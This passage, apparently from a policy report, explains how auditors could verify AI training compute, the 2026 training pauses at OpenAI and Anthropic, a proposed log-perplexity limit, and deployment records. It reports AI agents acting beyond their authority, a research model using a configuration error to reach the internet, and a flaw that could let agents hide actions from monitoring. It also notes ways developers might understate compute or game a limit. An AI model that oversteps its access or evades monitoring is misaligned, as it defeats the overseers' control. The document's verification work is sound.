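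The developer does not count the 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the parent in either case. The exclusion has a sensible rationale, since a tiny student would otherwise be assigned an enormous total that was a poor guide to its abilities. But it also gives developers a way to produce a capable model with a low count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries among the ways around compute thresholds.

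**Merged models.** Engineers sometimes average the weights of two models to make a third. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the merged weights. Suppose both models started from the same base, which took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each then received 10^25 FLOP of separate reinforcement learning. Adding their totals gives 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but this counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second total seems arithmetically right to me, but the guidelines don't explicitly address models that share a base, so the auditor needs a record of which checkpoint each model came from to find any double counting.

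**One base, several products.** The same problem arises without a merger. A company might take a base model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and give it 10^25 FLOP of extra training for a coding product and 2 × 10^25 for a general assistant. The products' totals are 8.5 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^25, which add up to 1.8 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 1.05 × 10^26 operations because the sum counts the base model twice. An auditor should keep each product's total, which is relevant to what that product can do, and also the number of operations performed, which can be compared with the logs. It is unclear which figure the European rules require here, because the Commission might regard the two products as versions of a single model.

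**Long reinforcement learning.** Erben and colleagues reported that developers typically used most of their training compute for pretraining, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model for later training. They acknowledged that they probably would not have expected this a year earlier. The larger this share is, the more it matters what counts as reinforcement learning.

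During reinforcement learning the model writes many attempts, and the software may use only some of them to update the weights. Suppose the invented model wrote 1.4 × 10^13 tokens and learned from 2 × 10^12. Writing took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and learning took 0.6 × 10^25, which add up to the 2.0 × 10^25 in the logs. An engineer who counted only the updates would report a total of 8.1 × 10^25 for the model instead of 9.5 × 10^25. The European guidelines' rule for synthetic data should cover these attempts because they are private text generated for training, although the guidelines don't mention them by name.

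Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but doesn't address the compute used to run it. Running a reward model as large as the invented model on every attempt would take another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting this would raise the total to 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP.

**Compute spent on answers.** A model also uses compute every time it answers a question. If the invented model produced 10^12 tokens a day for customers, it would use 10^24 FLOP a day and match its pretraining compute after 75 days. This isn't training compute, because the AI Act refers to activities that enhance the model before deployment. But some models, such as OpenAI's o1, give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so two services with identical weights can differ a good deal in what they can do. An auditor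 should check how much compute per answer the evaluators allowed in their tests, and whether customers can get more.

The distinction no longer holds when a company trains its next model on answers it originally generated for customers. The company might object to counting the compute used to generate those answers, since it would have used it anyway. Under the Commission's reasoning about private synthetic data, the company should probably count it, but nobody appears to have settled the question.

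### Effective compute

Effective compute, the quantity behind Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, adjusts training compute for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × M

The efficiency multiplier, M, is the compute the reference model's methods would need to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new methods need. If the new methods need a quarter as much, M is 4. An auditor checking one of Anthropic's decisions from 2025 would need both the compute and the multiplier.

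To estimate the multiplier, engineers can train one series of small models with the old methods and another with the new ones. They measure each model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting text it hasn't seen, and fit a curve to each series showing how error falls as compute rises. They then choose a level of error and use the curves to compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it.

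The difficulty is that the small models are much smaller than the one the company is about to train. Suppose the new methods are four times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP. Under the old methods, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, and under the new ones to the power −0.052. The curves are almost parallel, but the multiplier grows with compute raised to the power 0.04, because 0.052 divided by 0.050 is 1.04. At 10^26 FLOP, it is:

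M = 4 × (10^4)^0.04 ≈ 5.8

An engineer who assumed that the multiplier stayed at 4 would understate effective compute by nearly a third. Small errors in measuring the slopes could cause a similar mistake in either direction.

Testing the multiplier with larger models would help, but Erben and colleagues describe the necessary experiments as prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund some of them. A cheaper approach is to compare existing models. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart from the research organisation Epoch AI that plots the log-perplexity of 231 language models against their publication date and training compute. Researchers can use such data to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. However, this estimate is an average across many developers, and an auditor needs the multiplier for one company.

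The multiplier also depends on which result is measured, because reinforcement learning may improve log-perplexity only a little. Erben and colleagues point out that training after pretraining can substantially improve particular skills with fairly little compute, and that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. A multiplier based on coding tests could therefore be quite different from one based on predicting text. Both might be correct, so the policy has to specify which one it means.

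These uncertainties greatly affect when a company must test. If physical compute stays constant and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, effective compute quadruples after 12 × ln 4 / ln g months. The table below compares the threefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year with two faster rates. In its last column, physical compute also grows fourfold a year, the lower end of the range that Erben and colleagues give for notable models between 2018 and 2024.

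| Assumed yearly growth in efficiency | Months to a fourfold rise, with constant physical compute | Months to a fourfold rise, with physical compute growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 | 7 |
| 6 times | 9 | 5 |
| 60 times | 4 | 3 |

If physical compute stayed constant, the same trigger could require a test after four months or not for more than a year. At the two lower rates, Anthropic's separate six-month limit would have applied first.

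The counting rule also affects the trigger. Suppose the company last assessed a model trained with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it counts the invented model at 9.5 × 10^25, an efficiency gain of about 26% is enough to reach the fourfold trigger. If it leaves out the attempts written during reinforcement learning and counts 8.1 × 10^25, the gain has to be about 48%. A company could also lower the ratio by counting kinds of compute for the old model that it leaves out for the new one, so an auditor should check that it used the same rule for both.

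### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor should start with a record of every job, however small. Each record should give the job's times, the chips used, the measured utilisation and the number of tokens processed. It should also identify the checkpoint the job started from and any it produced. The auditor can then trace a released model back through earlier checkpoints and add up the compute used to produce it.

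Each job should have a stated purpose, preferably one the team entered before the job began. A label added months later is much less useful, because by then the company knows whether calling a run an "experiment" would keep a model below a threshold. The labels can be checked against the checkpoints. A job labelled as an experiment was part of training if it produced weights that ended up in a product.

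The company should also write down its counting rule before it knows the total. The rule should cover abandoned runs, generated text, merged weights and reward models, since how these are counted can move a model across a compute threshold. In Europe, developers should already be estimating their total before the large pretraining run starts, so the auditor can compare that estimate with the result. A large difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a decision to extend reinforcement learning, but the company should be able to identify that decision.

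Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the model-based and the hardware-based estimate. Someone who wanted to understate the total would then have to falsify two sets of figures consistently. The researchers also suggest looking into any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Such performance would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove the report false, because the developer may have found better methods.

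Finally, the auditor should reconcile the jobs with all the chip time the company had. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out the ideal, which is that declared uses add up to 100% of the compute used. In the invented case, 50,000 chips running for 70 days provide 84 million chip-hours, and the accounts might look like this:

| Work | Chip-hours (millions) | Utilisation | FLOP | Part of the model's total? |
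|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 41.7 | 50% | 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 25% | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Abandoned run | 8.9 | 50% | 1.6 × 10^25 | Only if engineers reused its weights |
| Experiments | 6.5 | 30% | 0.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Evaluations | 4.2 | 20% | 0.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Idle or under repair | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | No |

The average utilisation is still 40%, but applying it to individual jobs would underestimate pretraining at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and overestimate reinforcement learning at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately when the number of chips changes, and an auditor should do the same when the type of work changes.

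The accounts are only as accurate as the inventory of chips. If the company actually had 60,000 chips, the 10,000 left out of the inventory could have performed another 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 70 days at 50% utilisation, enough to train a separate model well above the European threshold. The inventory has to include rented chips and chips used to serve customers, because a company could run training jobs on either. Electricity records provide another check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers' technical documentation must cover energy consumption as well as computational resources.

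These records still come mainly from the company. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the jurisdictions it examined, including the EU, had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that produce signed measurements of their own activity, which would make the logs harder to alter, but for now auditors have to work with ordinary logs.

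No real set of accounts will balance exactly, so the auditor has to decide how much unexplained chip time to accept. In the invented case, 2% of the chip-hours could provide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, too little to train a model above the European threshold. For a company with ten such clusters, the same 2% would provide about three times the compute needed.

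## Checking a training limit or a pause from outside

When a company promises to stop training, or to keep its models below some limit, outsiders have to work out what its chips were doing without seeing the job logs. Several cases arose in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after AI agents had acted beyond their authority. Both companies explained what they had changed, but neither appears to have published records that would let an outsider establish that the training had stopped.

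### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI did not give the pause's start or end date, list the runs it had stopped, or say how much chip time was involved. Outsiders learned about the pause after it was over, too late to observe it.

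On 1 September, OpenAI also changed its description of the same two weeks, calling them a pause in "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". This may be narrower than the August description or a looser summary of it. A list of runs would show which.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted OpenAI referring to "runs", in the plural, and reported that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The company called the large run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. If it had not, the job logs would contain no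 interruption, and a reviewer would need the original schedule to see any delay.

The closest thing to outside confirmation is in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), where a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. That confirms what OpenAI told the government, but the official didn't claim to know what was running on OpenAI's chips.

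OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have started around 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. That date may be a misprint for 20 September. If it is correct, OpenAI waited about 18 days before it stopped training, which would matter a good deal in judging its response.

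OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its training environment, and they had found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI found a real security problem, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning had stopped in the meantime.

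METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had more access than most outsiders. On 22 October they published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, in which they found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review did not check whether training had stopped.

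Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, with the software in which the model attempts them and the means of scoring its attempts. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments still needed a manual review, and others an updated classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, its own.

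Anthropic apparently didn't publish how many environments it paused or what share of its training they made up. No outsider appears to have confirmed the pause, and it is unclear whether or when the last paused environments returned to use. A training run can drop some environments and continue with the rest, so the chips may have been used as much as before.

*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company stopped everything. Its author also suspects that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around this time, had finished training some time earlier. If so, the release was consistent with a pause. Product launches are a poor guide to current training because testing and other release preparations can take weeks.

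### What outsiders can see for themselves

A large data centre is difficult to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of such sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to be removed. An analyst can count the cooling units in an image, estimate how much heat they can handle, and use that to estimate the site's power capacity and then its number of chips.

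Suppose a site can supply 75 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site can run 50,000 chips, the same number the invented company had in the last section. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip it could run 62,500, and at 2 kilowatts only 37,500. Chip purchase figures can narrow this range, but they may cover several sites, and they leave out chips the company rents.

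These estimates can sometimes rule out a breach. Suppose a company has only 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. They could perform at most 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 70 days, so the company can't have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in that time, whatever its logs contain. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the capacity estimate couldn't show whether the company had exceeded it.

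Epoch also estimates the training compute of individual models, using the two formulas from the last section when it can find the inputs. When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch may compare the model's test results with those of models whose compute it knows better. It expects the estimates it grades "confident" to be within about a factor of three of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. If a "confident" estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, so the estimate doesn't settle whether California's law applies. There appear to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

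A pause is harder to detect than a large model. If a company interrupts a 100-day run for 14 days and never makes up the time, the model is trained with 14% less compute. That difference is too small to detect with an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three.

A data centre's capacity also doesn't show what it is doing. The invented company's 50,000 chips could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks at 40% utilisation. The building would look the same from above whether they were pretraining a model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of small experiments. Chips are expensive, so a company that pauses one run has a strong reason to give them other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its long hold, so even an accurate reading of its electricity use might have shown no fall.

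The electricity supplier might learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern. A supplier with detailed measurements could perhaps notice when a large pretraining run stopped, but neither company had announced a pause in pretraining alone.

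### What a cloud provider could report

Cloud providers are better placed, because AI companies rent many of their chips from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators use these providers as intermediaries. A provider already knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. It could keep these records for a regulator, check the customer's identity, compare the customer's claims with its own measurements, and cut off access to the chips if the customer broke the rules.

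Billing records are good evidence that a company kept to a compute limit because they show the most compute it could have used. If a company's invoices cover 20 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, those chips performed at most 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so no model trained entirely on them can have passed 10^26 FLOP. The reviewer needs to know that the company had no other chips, but not what it did with these.

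Invoices are much weaker evidence for a pause. Large customers often reserve chips for months or years and pay for them whether used or not, so the bill for a paused cluster may be the same as for a busy one. The provider would need to measure activity, such as how hard the chips were working and how much data passed between them.

Heim and colleagues thought providers could use such measurements to classify workloads without reading the customer's code or data. Pretraining keeps a large group of closely connected chips busy for weeks, with a lot of data moving between them. Requests from a model's users tend to vary with the time of day, and many small groups of chips can handle them separately. But a customer could alter these patterns to mislead the provider, so a method that works on honest customers may fail on dishonest ones.

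Billing and identity records already exist, but providers have no general duty to report large training runs to regulators. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such a duty for runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement a year later.

Two practical problems would remain even with such a duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several providers, so someone would have to add up the records. Otherwise, a company could split a training run between providers and keep each part below the reporting level. The providers also have a financial interest in these companies, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. When Google trains its own models in its own data centres, it is both provider and developer, so its records add no independent check.

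### What the chips could record

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check training without relying on the cloud provider. Each chip would occasionally record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the checkpoint that matched each hash and the part of the transcript that explained it. They would then rerun selected stretches of training to see whether they got the same weights.

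The inspectors could examine a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a company has 60,000 chips and is using 10,000 of them for an undeclared run. Each randomly chosen chip has a one-in-six chance of exposing the run, so a sample of 25 would miss it only about 1% of the time. If the run used only 600 chips, the inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. But they can choose only from chips they know about, so Shavit's design also depends on tracking chips through the supply chain to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster.

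Rerunning the training is more demanding. For the hypothetical pretraining run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, repeating just 1% would occupy 1,000 chips for about 17 days at 50% utilisation. The inspectors would need chips they trusted. The developer would have to allow its weights and data onto those chips, or the inspectors would have to work inside the developer's buildings.

Honest reruns can also give different results. Chips round off their calculations, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounding. These small differences accumulate over many steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded some of the rounding decisions during training and reused them in the rerun. They reproduced training exactly on different types of chip, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, about one four-thousandth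 the size of the invented model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested related methods for checking which data had produced a set of weights, also on models far smaller than today's.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Recent data-centre chips from Nvidia can sign a statement identifying themselves and the software that controls them, and an outsider can check the signature. That would help inspectors confirm that a chip was genuine, but not how much training it had done. The signed activity measurements from the last section, and Shavit's record of weights, would need further features that no chipmaker appears to offer for this purpose.

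*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study cited in the last section for the utilisation range, describes six largely independent layers of verification. They combine security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and human sources such as whistleblower programmes, so that a cheat who defeated one layer would still have to defeat the rest. According to the study, many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. Whistleblower programmes, though, need no new hardware, and an engineer would probably know whether a large run had stopped.

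A company could make its next pause easier to check, without waiting for new chips, by publishing the hash of the run's latest checkpoint on the day it stopped. After the restart, a reviewer could rerun the first few steps from that checkpoint and compare the result with the company's next checkpoint. A close enough match would show that the run had resumed from where it stopped. The company might still have trained a copy during the pause, so the reviewer would also need an account of how it used its chips during that time. But publishing the hash would take almost no effort, and it would at least establish the date and identify the model.

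### Why reinforcement learning is hard to spot

Most of these methods work best on pretraining, but the companies were pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating text. In the invented run, 70% of the compute went into generating attempts and 30% into adjusting the weights. Generating an attempt takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, and the chips doing it can even be in a different building from those adjusting the weights. They send back text, which takes up little space, and receive new weights from time to time.

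Such training still differs from serving customers. Someone or something has to score the attempts, the weights change during the run, and a group of chips has to perform the updates. A provider might notice new weights arriving every few minutes or hours on machines that were supposedly serving customers. It might also compare the amount of text those machines generated with the amount customers paid for. If the machines generated ten times as much, the provider could ask what the rest was used for.

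The company could honestly answer that its staff were using the model, that its testers were evaluating it, or that its researchers were generating text to train another model. These activities closely resemble the part of reinforcement learning in which a model writes text. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to find out whether the text was later used to change any weights. That evidence is in the company's internal job logs and checkpoint histories.

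A pause in "reinforcement learning" is harder to check than a pause in all work by a particular model. If OpenAI had promised not to run any copy of a model for 11 days, inspectors could treat any activity by that model as a breach. But if the pause allows evaluations and internal use, the same activity might be permitted or forbidden depending on how the output is used.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on log-perplexity

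A limit could instead apply to a property of the finished model, which an inspector can measure after training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026 in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, which the last section used to measure algorithmic progress. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. His example of a milestone is finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

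OpenAI published several of its own measurements with the proposal. They apply to base models, which have been pretrained but haven't yet had the later work that turns them into products. The table's last column converts each value into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki or Microsoft associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
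|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | Similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| Range ahead | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known | 50–51% |

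Pachocki argues that pretraining creates abilities and that later training mostly brings them out. If that is right, a fall in log-perplexity is an early sign of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Such a fall would also reflect better algorithms, including any designed by AI systems. He thinks AI could begin producing a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

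PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he proposed no value for the first limit and no date. Choosing the value would take a lot of guesswork. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Mowshowitz questions how much of the jump in mathematics the measure explains. OpenAI was improving many things at once, so log-perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without the first causing much of the second.

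OpenAI concedes that log-perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. These gains have been large. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit somewhat below GPT-4's score might therefore have permitted nearly all the progress of those years. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, which makes the measure more useful now than it would have been in 2025. But a company that reached the limit could still improve its models by using its chips for reinforcement learning.

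A given fall in log-perplexity is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would be 38% of the improvement still possible. If it were 0.30, the same fall would be only 13%. OpenAI expects that, near the lowest possible score, small improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

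Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically why a less accurate model can get a better score. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two answers. One gives its preferred answer a probability of 95% and is right 80% of the time. The other gives its preferred answer 75% and is right 78% of the time. The first is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.64 against 0.53, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. This matters less for a trend across several generations of models than for a strict limit, where two similar models could fall on opposite sides.

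### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft has already shown that two companies can use the same test. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported the score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base after OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. The scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suleyman supported OpenAI's decision to publish its figures, but he didn't agree to a limit in the statement Mowshowitz quotes.

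Most companies use different tokenisers. A tokeniser that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, and each tends to be easier, so the average error falls without the model being any better. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by 0.693 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another scores 0.75 with tokens that average 3.5 bytes. The first predicts the text better despite its higher score, because it scores 0.29 in bits per byte and the second scores 0.31. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, developed another correction for tokenisers and used it to compare published models. They found that Llama Scout, a model from Meta, did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters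 at a time.

Neither correction accounts for differences in training data. OpenAI's test is a fixed snapshot of the company's internal code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times. A developer that trains mainly on code will do better on this test than one that trains mainly on books, even if the second developer's model is more capable overall. OpenAI acknowledges that, for this reason, code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A shared limit would need a test with several kinds of text, and the companies would have to agree on how much each kind should count.

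Changes within one company can also cause problems. OpenAI adopted a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it had little held-out text.

### What a verifier would need to confirm the number

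The measurement takes little compute. For the invented model, running a million tokens of test text takes about 10^18 FLOP, or five minutes on eight chips at 40% utilisation. An inspector could therefore repeat it many times, provided the company gave access to the base model and the probability the model assigned to each token. Access to the service customers use is not enough, because it runs a later version of the model.

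The inspector would need to know exactly how the company calculated its figure, including the tokeniser, the test text, and how much preceding text the model was given for each prediction, since more context usually makes prediction easier. The amount of test text also matters. If the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, a test of 10,000 independent tokens has a margin of error of about ±0.03, which is wider than the whole range from 0.68 to 0.70. A million tokens would reduce the margin to ±0.003, although tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true margin would be larger.

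The inspector must also confirm that the company has supplied the right checkpoint. Under a limit on log-perplexity, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, unlike in most AI tests, which reward a high score. It could submit an earlier checkpoint, or train a copy briefly so that it predicted the test text badly but kept nearly all its other abilities. Keeping the test text secret would make this harder. So would testing the model on new text chosen by the inspector, because a sudden difference between the scores on the two texts would be suspicious.

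The inspector could connect the measured model with the one in use by tracing the released product's checkpoints back to the base model. Rerunning a short stretch of the later training would test whether that history was genuine. Alternatively, the company could publish a hash of the base model when pretraining ended and give the inspector the matching file. The hash would be more convincing if the company published it before anybody knew the score.

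So far, OpenAI and Microsoft have each supplied the figures for their own models. Microsoft had access to the test text and used it to measure its own model, but it hasn't reported checking any of OpenAI's. Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He suggests that securities law may make this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock market listing ends.

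An accurate measurement of one model would not show that a company had stayed within a shared limit, because the company might have trained another model or continued pretraining the same one after the inspector left. An inspector would need notice of each large pretraining run and access to checkpoints while it was under way, because a model could cross the limit weeks before the run ended. To find a run that the company hadn't declared, the inspector would also need an inventory of the company's chips and a record of how they were used.

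## Establishing what was deployed, when, and on whose decision

Companies seldom release a frontier model to the public in one step, so an auditor has to decide which step counts as deployment. Researchers first try the model in a sealed environment. Employees then start using it for ordinary work, a few partner companies get access, some paying customers follow, and eventually anyone can sign up. If the company promised to finish its tests "before deployment", it may be months early or months late, depending on which step counts.

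### What counts as deployment

As Kwon and Casper explain, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both treat a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party. Giving it to a dozen partner companies would normally count, although California makes an exception for access meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal use is not deployment under either law, but large developers must review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how far the company relies on the results.

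European law is less clear. Under the AI Act, a company can put an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to cover a tool for its own staff. But the duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market. Kwon and Casper point to one of the Act's recitals, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover most models in serious internal use, because staff usually work with a model connected to tools and company data. The reading is untested, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats the question as open.

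The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines deployment most narrowly, as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying non-compliant models therefore could not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

The companies' own categories differ again:

| Step | California and New York | OpenAI, November 2026 post | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
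| Researchers test the model in a sealed environment | Not deployment | Research stage | Not yet deployed |
| Employees use it for practical work | Not deployment, but "extensive" use requires a risk review | Internal deployment, after a safety review | Internal deployment; a Risk Report must cover the model only if its risks significantly exceed those already reported |
| Selected partners get access | Usually deployment | Unclear: external deployment means availability "more broadly" | Unclear: the policy distinguishes "publicly" from "internally" deployed models |
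| Anyone can use it | Deployment | External deployment, after a safety review | Public deployment; the next Risk Report must cover the model |

Partner access is hard to classify because a model that twelve outside companies use is no longer internal but is hardly public. An auditor should ask the company in writing how it classifies such a model, preferably before a dispute arises.

Researchers also disagree about what "internal deployment" means. Kwon and Casper use the term for systems available only within the organisation that built them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models the company has released. They count any model a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as research on new models, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure.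 If a model has been running training experiments since April and goes on sale in June, its internal deployment ends in June under the first definition and continues under the second. The second seems better for auditors, because the model keeps internal permissions that no customer gets.

Even an agreed definition may not produce a single date. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on. The company could record several dates: when anyone outside the training team first used the model, when it first did real work, when it first received permission to change shared code or launch jobs, and when all staff got access. The auditor can then use whichever date fits the commitment.

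### The record that would settle a dispute

For each step, the company should record the checkpoint, its test report, the safeguards in operation, who had access, the date, and who approved the step.

Since one product name can cover several checkpoints, the record should identify each by a hash of its weights file. But engineers commonly compress a model before deploying it, to make it cheaper to run, and this changes the hash. So the company also needs to log the conversion, so that the auditor can connect the compressed file with the one the testers examined.

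Safeguards and access should be recorded together because different safeguards may apply to users of the same product. OpenAI, for example, blocks certain cybersecurity requests from ordinary users of GPT-5.5 but allows them from people it has vetted. The auditor needs to know which version of the filter applied to which group, not just that a filter was on.

Some companies make it easier than others to find out who decides on deployment. At Anthropic, an auditor can learn from the company's policy whose approvals to ask for. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create.

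At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* confirms that management makes the final decision. Because management can reject the group's advice, an auditor should ask for the recommendation and the decision separately, and for the names of the people who decided.

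In its legal compliance framework, OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If OpenAI wrote in March that a model was safe because it couldn't reach the internet, and engineers connected it in May, an auditor could identify the date on which the approval needed to be reviewed.

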